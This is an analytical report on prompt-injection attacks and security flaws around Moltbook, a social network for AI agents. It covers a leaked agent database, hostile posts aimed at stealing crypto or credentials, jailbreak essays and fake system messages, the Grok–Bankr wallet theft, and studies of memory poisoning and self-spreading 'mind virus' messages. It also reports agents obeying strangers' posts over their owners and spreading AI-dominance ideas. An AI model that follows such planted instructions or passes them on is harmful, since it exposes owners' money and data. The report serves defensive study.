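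The database contained login tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone who had an agent's token could act as that agent on Moltbook. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations included working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys, so the leak extended beyond Moltbook. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently. 404 Media reported that the flaw let anyone take control of the site's agents, and Gizmodo reported that the exposed keys covered every agent on the platform.

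Wiz published a timeline of the repair, which took just over three hours from its first message:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed agent records |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the records of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
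| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed records, including about 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining records |

Wiz confirmed that it could change posts by replacing the text of a live post with a harmless test notice. The repair then blocked Wiz's access before Wiz could restore the original text. Wiz doesn't say how long the database had been open, or whether anyone had misused it.

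### Why changing posts is worse than reading secrets

The leak was serious for the people whose addresses and keys it exposed. It also gave a thief some influence over other agents. Kirk (2026) notes in *Agents run amok* that someone could have taken over a popular agent and used it to promote fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. But a new post from a stolen account still starts without votes and has to compete for attention.

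An edited post keeps its votes, friendly comments, author's name and ranking. Strange new text in a famous post would mostly confuse human readers, and someone would soon complain, but agents may act on it, using their owners' files and accounts. Because the list of top posts on Moltbook hardly changed and agents kept fetching them, one edit could have reached many of the active agents within hours.

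Checking a post once also doesn't protect against later edits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker could have altered posts that someone had already read and vetted. A filter therefore has to examine a post each time an agent fetches it.

Wiz demonstrated the flaw on posts, not on the instruction files that agents fetch at each check-in. Changing those files would have been even worse, because agents were already told to follow them.

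### What has changed since

Moltbook kept using remote instructions after the leak, and four days after the repair it had agents fetch them every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. On 8 February it limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, and on 25 February it began requiring them to solve a maths puzzle before a post became visible. The share of posts marked as spam still rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent in the following week, although Moltbook had relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time as it introduced the puzzle.

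The March version of the check-in file made replying to activity on the agent's own posts the first priority. This is sensible for conversation, but it also lets a stranger reach a particular agent more directly by commenting on one of its posts.

An OpenClaw update after the January version removes uneventful check-ins from the session's record. Zhang and colleagues think this helps only partly, because the agent still processes strangers' posts in the same session as its owner's requests.

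Much less is known about the mechanism under Meta. The last archived instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined date from 5 March, five days before the purchase. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" of agents and promised "secure agentic experiences", but did not say how agents would receive instructions. The revised terms that DigitalToday reported do not guarantee that AI-generated content is reliable. Owners can open their agent's heartbeat file to check whether it still fetches instructions from the site.

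## Which attacks have been seen on social platforms, and how common are they?

Researchers have found thousands of hostile posts on Moltbook. Some are designed to steal cryptocurrency or passwords, and others to collect votes, make agents delete their accounts or persuade them to ignore their rules. Estimates of the hostile share of the site's content range from about 1.5 to 28 per cent, mainly because the studies count different things. They all count attempts, and none measures how often attempts succeed. At least one well-documented attack succeeded on X, where an attacker used the chatbot Grok to take about $174,000 in cryptocurrency.

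### What the attackers want

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attempt to steal cryptocurrency through Moltbook. An account posted that its owner abused it and that it was sharing the key to the owner's wallet in revenge. The post was bait to get other agents to read the account's other threads, which contained official-looking instructions for building a skill that would transfer funds without asking the owner to confirm. The attack could work only on an agent with access to a wallet, and Zenity did not establish whether any agent lost money.

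Other accounts tried to profit from agents that trade. The security company Permiso mentions pump schemes, in which promoters drive up the price of a coin and then sell, in *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, a report on its own investigation. When 10a Labs grouped the malicious posts in its sample by content, the largest group was a scam offering automated trading signals.

Some posts try to obtain credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to an account or service. The crudest that 10a Labs found asked other agents for their secret keys. A subtler post offered free use of an expensive Claude model through a stranger's server. An agent that accepted might keep working normally, but whoever ran the server could read everything the agent sent to its model and change the answers. Other posts presented a dangerous command as the way to join a project, such as a "hospital" or a government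 for agents.

Some posts are written to collect votes. Zenity Labs saw one that opened with an announcement that it was already popular, which seemed to attract upvotes from other agents. Some commenters recognised the trick and explained why it worked. On 31 January, two accounts published 1,884 posts that imitated hidden system messages and contained fake commands to upvote and follow.

Permiso found another kind of attack after setting up an OpenClaw agent, Rufio, to hunt for threats. Rufio posted warnings on Moltbook, and an account using the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied with instructions meant to make Rufio delete its own account. The same account tried to get agents to change the file where OpenClaw stores their personality and beliefs, a change that would outlast the session. Permiso also found an account that published a "trust index" of agents with invented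 statistics, apparently to gain authority.

Attempts to persuade agents to ignore their rules were often written as philosophy. Permiso found two accounts spreading a jailbreak text called "Liberation Protocol", and *Agents in the Wild* describes popular essays that urged agents to break free from human control. An essay that doesn't ask the agent to do anything specific is closer to persuasion than to prompt injection.

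### A theft on X

The theft through Grok took place in early May 2026 and involved a second agent, which belonged to Bankr. Bankr is a cryptocurrency service that takes orders through X and gives a wallet to every account that interacts with it. Grok's account therefore had a wallet, although nobody at xAI managed it.

According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that switched on Bankr's full transfer functions. The attacker then wrote a reply that got Grok to issue a transfer order. Bankr's agent carried out the order, sending the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

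Bankr confirmed that prompt injection caused the transfer. About 80 per cent of the money has since been returned. A group from the token's community says the attacker offered to return it only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details.

Bankr's agent accepted Grok's posts as orders, so the attack worked even though Grok had no payment tool of its own. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this, but the company dropped the safeguard when it rewrote the software. It has since introduced a stricter block.

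### What the studies counted

Simula Research Laboratory published the first count in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). Its researchers collected 19,802 posts during Moltbook's first days and found that 506 of them (2.6 per cent) contained prompt injections aimed at the agents reading them.

*Agents in the Wild* searched posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 instances, equal to about 3.3 per cent of the items searched. It classed 61.5 per cent of these instances as "API injection", which seems to mean text written like commands to a website's programming interface. Another 31.9 per cent were social engineering, which exploits the reader's trust or emotions, and only 3.7 per cent were prompt injection.

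That last share comes to about 590 instances. In a separate search of the same posts and comments for leaks and manipulation, the study counted 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including stock prompt-injection phrases. That is almost nine times as many, although both counts seem to describe the same thing.

Keyword searches can also count discussions of attacks as attacks. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) found "injection-related content" in 1.5 per cent of posts, but a post could qualify just by mentioning a technique. They put 12.8 per cent of posts in a broader "adversarial" class.

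Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, report that 18.4 per cent of posts contained "action-inducing" language. A single word such as "use", "run" or "should" was enough for a post to qualify, so advice to use a strong password would count. Manik and Wang say their method does not try to infer harmful intent, so the figure is not a count of attacks. It does suggest that posts telling agents to do things are common on Moltbook, which makes a hostile one harder to notice.

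10a Labs used a language model to classify posts as benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious class, which covered scams, credential theft, destructive commands and similar attacks, made up 1.48 per cent of posts. The harmful classes together made up 18.28 per cent, but most of that was "manipulative" rhetoric, such as flattery or appeals to fear. 10a Labs acknowledges that the manipulative class may be too broad.

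*Form Without Function* used nearly the same classes but put 27.6 per cent of items in the harmful ones and 7.2 per cent in the malicious one, almost five times 10a Labs' share. It covered a longer period and included comments, which made up 84 per cent of its items. The labelling method probably also affected the results. Its software compared each text with groups of posts that people had already labelled, and gave it the label of the most similar group. Texts on the same subject tend to be similar whatever their purpose, so an honest post about a token could get the same label as a scam. The software labelled 48 per cent of items about economics as malicious, but only 0.06 per cent of those about identity.

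*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a study by a master's student, used keywords to identify injections and found them in 10.07 per cent of items. Its categories included marketing, which few other researchers would count as injection. The study also reports a rate of 18.85 per cent for an earlier, smaller sample, but its own counts for that sample, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, give 8.8 per cent. The rate therefore rose slightly as the sample grew, although Keane describes a fall and offers an explanation for it.

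The same method gave 0.5 per cent on Clawk and 2.5 per cent on 4claw, two other agent networks. Moltbook may be worse than both, but the small samples and the error make the comparison hard to trust.

| Study | Sample | Period (2026) | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simula Research Laboratory | 19,802 posts | 28–31 January | Prompt injections | 2.6% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | 28 January–5 February | Text matching attack patterns | 3.3% |
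| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Not stated | Words that prompt action | 18.4% |
| *Behind the Prompt* | 370,737 posts | 28 January–8 February | Injection-related content | 1.5% |
| | | | Adversarial content | 12.8% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | 28 January–13 February | Malicious posts | 1.5% |
| | | | All harmful posts | 18.3% |
| *Form Without Function* | 394,221 posts, 2,100,589 comments | 27 January–9 March | Malicious items | 7.2% |
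| | | | All harmful items | 27.6% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | From February | Text matching injection keywords | 10.1% |

10a Labs' 1.48 per cent is probably the best estimate of explicit attacks in posts, because a security expert reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious. It could still be too low, because the only human check on unflagged posts was a sample of about 400 posts from all the classes.

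Even if only 1.48 per cent of posts were malicious, agents would encounter attacks routinely. In February, an agent following Moltbook's instructions fetched up to 40 posts at each check-in. If malicious posts were evenly spread, it would have received at least one on almost half of its visits. Many came in bursts, however, so most visits were probably safer than this and some were much worse.

All the samples with a stated period end by 9 March, the day before Meta bought the site. The figures may no longer hold.

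### The effect of a few accounts

The flood of fake system messages on 31 January was part of a larger burst of posts from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. They published 7,179 posts that day, 4,999 of them in a single minute. If 10a Labs classed all of these as harmful, they account for about a sixth of the harmful posts in its 17-day sample. A study of that week alone would find a much higher rate of harmful posts, and one that began in February would miss the flood. *Agents in the Wild* found that attacks reached 20 per cent of content on the second day and soon settled at about 4 per cent.

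Other studies also found that a few accounts produced a disproportionate share of the harmful content. Simula Research Laboratory traced 86 per cent of the manipulative content in its sample to one actor. In *Form Without Function*, ten authors out of 30,528 produced 20.5 per cent of the harmful items. Some of these accounts posted almost only harmful content, while the most prolific mainly repeated near-identical comments. One account wrote 27 per cent of the injections in Keane's first sample but only 3.1 per cent in the larger one.

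The share of hostile posts is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers or to how many different attacks a defender has to deal with. *Behind the Prompt* found that 32.9 per cent of all posts in its sample were duplicates, with the same title and text.

Malicious comments often appear under harmless posts. *Form Without Function* used software to label posts and comments, and reports that only 19.9 per cent of malicious comments were under posts also labelled malicious. An agent that avoids suspicious posts can still come across an attack in the replies to an ordinary one.

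### Do attacks attract more engagement?

*Agents in the Wild* reports that attack posts get six times the engagement of normal posts, with an average score of 309.3 compared with 51.3. It concludes that Moltbook's ranking system amplifies hostile content.

The scores are not a believable record of what agents liked. The four highest-scoring attack posts had between 585,886 and 730,718 points each, but the study's data contained only 27,269 agents. Each agent would have had to vote about 27 times to produce the top score. Moltbook had many more registered accounts, but nearly all were dormant.

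One of the study's examples, a post called "The Scoreboard is Fake", reported a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once. This flaw could explain the top four posts' scores. The study does not show that anyone used it on those posts, but the flaw makes very high scores hard to trust.

Those four posts had about 2.77 million points between them, at least 56 per cent of all the points that attack posts received. This share is a minimum because it treats all 15,915 attack instances as posts, when some were comments. Without the four, the average attack post would have at most 136 points, or 2.6 times the normal score. Some of the remaining scores may also be inflated.

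Comments are a better measure because the voting flaw did not affect them. Attack posts received 8.0 comments on average, about twice as many as normal posts, which received 3.8. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four automated accounts had produced 32 per cent of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5 per cent after Moltbook intervened. Three of the four top attack posts in *Agents in the Wild* came from accounts among the site's four busiest commenters, each with more than 19,000 comments.

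The study is right that high-scoring attacks were a danger, because even a faked score can put a post in front of many agents. But its figures don't show that agents prefer attacks to other posts.

### How agents replied

*Agents in the Wild* also classified the replies to attack posts. Agents responded defensively in 7.5 per cent of replies, for example by warning others or reporting the post. They went along with the attack in 4.9 per cent and discussed it as philosophy in 17.0 per cent. The remaining replies were neutral.

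The study presents the philosophical replies as a weakness and suggests that the training that makes agents thoughtful also leads them to treat attacks as interesting ideas. This seems too harsh, because the highest-scoring attacks included essays about autonomy, and an agent can discuss an essay without following its advice.

The 4.9 per cent figure describes only what agents wrote, so it is not a success rate. An agent can write a comment agreeing to an instruction and then not carry it out, or carry it out without commenting. About half of the comments in the sample were exact copies of others, so the percentages partly reflect how often accounts repeated the same text.

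Manik and Wang found more cautionary replies under posts with action-inducing language than under other posts, and interpret this as agents beginning to police one another. The difference may have a simpler explanation, because the researchers identified caution by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which are likely to come up whenever agents discuss running software, whether or not anyone is objecting to the post.

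The individual warnings that Zenity Labs saw are more convincing. Under the posts designed to steal cryptocurrency, some agents analysed the attack in detail and told others not to process the text. One pointed out that the attack might spread from agent to agent. Such a warning can help an agent that reads the comments before acting, but not one that has already followed the post's instructions.

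### Secrets that agents posted themselves

Some agents published credentials where any visitor could read them. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used software to remove personal information from 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments before release. They found passwords, API keys (which let a program use an online service) and seed phrases (lists of words that give full control of a cryptocurrency wallet). The software masked something in 0.47 per cent of the text fields, but this figure includes every kind of personal information, so the share with credentials must be smaller.

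It is unclear how many of the credentials were real. *Agents in the Wild* found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents, including at least one in Anthropic's format. *Form Without Function* searched a much larger collection and found far fewer: 13 general API keys, 67 passwords and a handful of keys for named services such as GitHub. The gap suggests that many of the 572 were false matches. Some may have been invented examples in posts about setting up software.

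*Form Without Function* also tested the keys it could, and none worked. Some were several days old by then, so the paper cautions that their owners may have cancelled them. For general keys and passwords, it was often unclear which service to try.

Broader counts of leaks are even less reliable. *Agents in the Wild* lists 25,376 possible security issues, but these include every mention of the file that holds an agent's personality, and one account produced 8,118 of them. Still, a single working key is enough to cause a loss, and an attacker can collect keys from public posts without deceiving any agent. These leaks are separate from the credentials in Moltbook's exposed database.

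### Who wrote the posts?

OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so Li reasoned that agents left alone would post at regular intervals and that human intervention would make the timing irregular. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9 per cent fell in between.

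After the database leak, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, far more than usual. This is good evidence that accounts with irregular timing had attentive owners, but owners who quickly reconnect their agents don't necessarily write the agents' posts.

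*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting suggests a machine, but argues that irregular posting does not prove that a person was involved. An agent may respond to a mention, retry after an error, or stop because its owner has shut the laptop. It may also check the site and choose not to post. Moltbook also switched to more frequent check-ins during Li's two-week sample, which could make even a perfectly punctual agent look irregular.

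The error can also go the other way, because a person can instruct an agent to publish advertisements on a strict schedule. Li looked for signs of human direction in the posts' content, such as promotional language, and found no significant link with timing. Li concludes that content and timing capture different kinds of human influence. The lack of a link also means that the content does not independently support the 54.8 per cent figure.

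It may be impossible to tell whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own initiative. *Behind the Prompt* argues that an agent's owner could have privately told it to write any given post, and outsiders cannot see such instructions. If an agent reacts to news faster than a person could type an order, that is some evidence of autonomy, but few posts meet this test. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

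The evidence of human direction is stronger for the most active attackers. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Michael Riegler says the most prolific manipulators, including TheHackerMan, "were instructed to have this behaviour." An agent on a heartbeat would not publish 4,999 posts in a minute, and 10a Labs thinks one person using a script was probably behind both accounts in the January flood. Permiso also found two accounts that ran injection attacks and shared a cryptocurrency wallet. The thousands of hostile posts aimed at agents on Moltbook may therefore come from a small number of people.

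## How often do agents do what a post tells them, and can the effect spread?

In a large test published in September 2026, attackers who had only one attempt got a leading model to obey them about 0.1% of the time. Attackers who could practise on the same tasks did far better. Nobody has measured the rate on a live social network, where an agent may read hundreds of hostile posts a month. The closest evidence is an experiment on Moltbook in early 2026, in which a harmless link drew visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses. Messages that copy themselves from agent to agent have worked in laboratories, but researchers who looked for them on Moltbook had found no very successful case by August 2026.

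### The link experiment

Zenity Labs wanted to know how many agents were really active on Moltbook, and whether a stranger's posts could direct them. It published posts with a link to its own website, which recorded each visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). In less than a week, the site received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 different addresses in more than 70 countries. Of these addresses, 468 were in the United States and 72 were in Germany.

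Zenity counts each address as an agent that read a post and decided to follow the link. Most of the visitors probably were agents, but the log records only connections, not what made them. Agents in the same office or data centre can share an address, and an agent on a laptop may use several in a week. People also browse Moltbook, as do programs that collect pages for search engines and researchers. Zenity's conclusion is more cautious than its headline figure and mentions "hundreds" of active agents.

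Zenity also could not calculate a success rate, because it could not tell how many agents had seen the posts. The share that followed the link would be half if 2,000 agents saw them, but only 2 per cent if 50,000 did. Luck seems to have mattered a good deal. Zenity's first post got five upvotes and some visits, while a modified version got no votes or comments, perhaps because few agents checked in while it was visible.

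The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* overstates the experiment's result by calling the network "hijacked" in its headline. Agents routinely open links in their work, and a visit alone does the owner very little harm. The visit does expose the agent to a page that the attacker controls completely and can change at any moment, and that Moltbook cannot moderate. But the agent would still have to follow an instruction on that page before its owner lost money or data.

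Zenity argues that a malicious actor could have used the same posts to deliver far more harmful instructions. Delivering them would have been easy, but Zenity's own laboratory results suggest that many agents would not have followed them. Zenity inserted one of its own posts into copies of Moltbook's feed and gave them to test agents running on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus, which were among the best models at the time. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections, and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. The live experiment is therefore good evidence that strangers' posts change what agents do, but it is only weak evidence of how many agents an attacker could take over.

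### What the newest models do in tests

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has some of the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) later announced an upgrade, so these figures describe a strong model from autumn 2026 but not the newest one.

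One of the tests came from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. It took 1,804 attacks from these competitions that had worked well across different models and used them in 37 scenarios. The attacks were meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and in 1.0 per cent with 15 attempts.

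Anthropic switched off its filters against prompt injection for this test but left on its standard filters for dangerous subjects, which can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 23 per cent of the test runs went to that model, with no clear effect on the success rate.

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the model and the type of task. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 9.2 per cent of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and in 24 to 53 per cent against most of the others. Against Fable 5.1, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, in 0.3 per cent when it wrote code, and in none when it used other tools. Agents reach Moltbook through an API, so the tool-use result is probably the closest match.

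That result is less reassuring because attackers can also invent new attacks. Anthropic itself warns that testing against a fixed collection can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that the company trained another model to invent attacks because its latest models were already getting top scores on the commonly used tests.

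Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built and trained. A new version of Shade succeeded in 56.87 per cent of its attempts to make Fable 5.1 follow injected instructions during coding tasks. When Anthropic switched on a filter that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the rate fell to 12.80 per cent. Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

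| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | Successful attempts with them | Scenarios with at least one success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

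In the browsing test, the safeguards also included a second filter, which blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them.

Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios that it was tested on, an advantage that a stranger on Moltbook would lack. A stranger also doesn't know how an owner has set up an agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. Anthropic describes the results as a useful stress test rather than a forecast.

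All of Shade's successes in the harder coding test also came when the older Opus 4.8 was answering. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. But an owner gets whichever model answers, so the 56.87 per cent figure more fairly describes the product without its injection filter. The filters are part of Anthropic's own products, so an OpenClaw agent that uses Claude as an outside model may run without them.

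Results for other autumn models are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress against injection in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick, repetitive work. That progress may matter more on social platforms, where owners who pay for frequent check-ins have a reason to choose a cheap model.

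OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 per cent for defence against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), so the defence failed in nearly 3 per cent of cases. The companies used different tests, so their results don't show that Sol is 29 times as easy to attack as Fable 5.1. An attack's success rate also means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

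The same model can get quite different scores when a test changes. In the summer, The Decoder reported that Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model and number of attempts. By then the test had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and some requests went to the older model, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that Opus 5 had become weaker.

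*FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, covers long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. No current model seems immune, although the best ones now resist most attacks that were not designed for the model's exact situation.

### How a small risk adds up

An agent with a heartbeat can encounter many attacks in a day. If it checks Moltbook every 30 minutes and reads 15 posts each time, it reads 720 posts a day. Simula Research Laboratory found that 2.6 per cent of posts were hostile in Moltbook's first days. At that rate, about 19 of the 720 posts would be attacks.

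Now assume that each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting any one of them, and a 98.1 per cent chance of resisting all 19. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remaining 1.9 per cent. In general, if p is the chance that a single attack succeeds and n is the number of attacks, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 30 days, the agent reads about 562 hostile posts. Even if it resists 99.9 per cent of attacks, the formula gives a 43 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, which its owner would probably not expect.

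The result is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that resisting one attack has no bearing on the next. Real attempts are often related. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a computer without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 200 attempts raised the figure to 78.6 per cent. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. If attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would reach 79 per cent after only eight. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so more attempts added little once attacks had succeeded in the easy ones.

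The formula was more accurate for Gray Swan's collection of attacks. Opus 5 followed the injected instructions in 0.4 per cent of single attempts. From that rate, the formula predicts a 5.8 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, fairly close to the measured 4.8 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never sees the same attack twice. On Moltbook, about a third of posts were duplicates, and the "Hot" list hardly changed for weeks. A post that fails to fool an agent will probably fail again half an hour later.

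Nor does every check-in necessarily include the feed. Zenity describes agents fetching posts every half-hour, but the instructions it quotes suggest checking the feed only every few hours. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Hostile posts in 30 days | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 562 | 43% |
| 1.48% of posts are hostile, as 10a Labs found | 320 | 27% |
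| The agent reads the feed every four hours | 70 | 6.8% |
| Only 50 of the hostile posts are different, and copies add no risk | 50 | 4.9% |
| Each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance | 562 | 5.5% |

The success rate is the least certain number in the example. One in 1,000 happens to match Fable 5.1's result for single attempts in Gray Swan's test. But those attacks had already worked on other models, while many hostile posts on Moltbook are crude, so an agent running Fable 5.1 should follow hostile posts less often than the example assumes. An agent with a weak or old model could follow them much more often. "Success" means only that the agent did something the attacker wanted, and the harm depends on what the agent can access.

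An attacker needs only some of the agents that read a post to obey it. If 10,000 agents read the post and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obeying, an average of ten will be taken over. That average is the same whether or not the agents fail independently. But if many of them use the same model, most posts may fool no agents while an occasional one fools a large number at once.

### Poisoned memory

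The calculation so far leaves out any effect a post has after the agent first reads it. If the agent saves false or slanted information from the post in its persistent memory, the post can also affect later sessions. Researchers call this memory poisoning. The owner may see nothing suspicious, because the agent can use the information in an answer weeks later, when it looks like something the agent has learned.

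Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper for a conference next year, tested a version of the attack that uses both a social feed and a skill. They built a local network modelled on Moltbook, filled it with discussions based on Reddit, and had an OpenClaw agent summarise popular threads every day. The attacker's comments gave no orders, only opinions, such as a preference for one brand over another or support for a rumour about which celebrities were dating. The agent also used a summarising skill from the attacker, which picked out these comments and had the agent save them as notes.

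The researchers then asked the agent about the subjects and used another model to judge whether its answers took the attacker's side. Across six smaller models, an average of 97.9 per cent of answers did, compared with 17.9 per cent when the agent's memory was clean. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, the share rose from 41.8 to 91.0 per cent. The agents repeated the opinions even though their notes recorded that they came from comments on a social feed.

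These percentages apply to an agent that has already installed the attacker's skill and read the comments, so they don't measure an ordinary Moltbook user's chance of falling victim. In a test on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Seo and colleagues also removed the skill's rules for choosing and recording comments. The share of answers on the attacker's side then fell to between 3 and 22 per cent, depending on the subject. For three of the four subjects, this was lower than with a clean memory. The comments alone had no clear effect, and most of the effect came from the skill.

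A misleading post can sometimes get into an agent's memory without a malicious skill, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Their agents had to save anything useful, and the post offered practical advice. An agent may have more reason to save a tip about software than a stranger's opinion of a politician. The two results are compatible and suggest that the risk depends heavily on what the agent is instructed to save.

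A model's existing knowledge gives some protection. Seo and colleagues planted notes supporting 200 well-known conspiracy theories about historical events, and only 28 per cent of the answers supported the theories. When they replaced the familiar names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63 per cent. An attacker is therefore likely to have more success with a new product or a fresh rumour than with a famous historical event.

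Slanted memory can also affect what an agent writes for its owner. Seo and colleagues had agents draft replies to emails on subjects the attacker had commented on. When the owner had expressed no view, at least 93 per cent of the drafts leaned towards the attacker's view. When the owner had clearly disagreed with the attacker, GPT-5.5 still softened the owner's position in at least 86.7 per cent of drafts. An owner who sends such replies without reading them closely could spread the attacker's opinion.

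### Can an attack pass from agent to agent?

A poisoned agent could also spread the attack to others, but it would have to keep the message, pass it on, and persuade the next agent to do the same. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports that self-copying messages have spread between agents this way in isolated laboratory tests, including across different agent frameworks.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) examined when such copying succeeds. It uses "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. Some of the examples were mild, such as devotion to whale welfare, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. An automated search wrote the messages carrying these ideas and kept the versions that spread best.

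In one experiment, researchers planted an idea in one of six agents that shared a coding project. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. Mild ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. One of the planted ideas, a belief in AI dominance, took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Ideas spread much less when the first infected agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea to the rest.

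A second experiment was closer to a large network of strangers. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context windows, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. Many ideas changed as agents retold them in their own words and mixed them with their existing instructions. After several meetings, an argument for AI rights might survive only as a vague promise to take other minds seriously. Requests for a particular action survived better because they included instructions to copy the text exactly.

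If p is the chance that an infected agent infects the next one it meets, the infection tends to grow only when each infected agent meets more than 1/p uninfected ones. In the tests of messages that asked for an action, p was 55 per cent when the text had reached a file that the software always adds to the model's instructions, so two meetings per agent would be enough. Agents that had saved the text elsewhere often overlooked it when they next woke up. For them, p was 17 per cent, so the infection would need about six meetings per agent to keep growing.

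Agents with no task of their own were easier to infect, while busy agents tended to forget to pass the message on. An agent that runs only to check a feed may therefore be at greater risk, though many Moltbook agents also have regular work. Stronger models were not always safer. In these meetings, GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions prevented almost all infections.

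Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried the same approach on a simulated version of Moltbook, where the message had to spread through posts. The automated search failed to find a post that kept spreading. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and the other posts in the feed weakened the effect. Even when a post infected the first agent, that agent's posts about the idea were too weak to infect others.

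One partial exception was a hybrid attack that combined a persuasive post with an ordinary malicious program, which spread moderately on Gemini 3 Flash. Once an agent ran the program, it rewrote the agent's instructions directly, so the idea no longer had to stay intact as agents retold it. This is closer to a traditional computer virus that uses a post to reach its next victim. It suggests that an agent is much harder to use this way if it cannot run programs from strangers.

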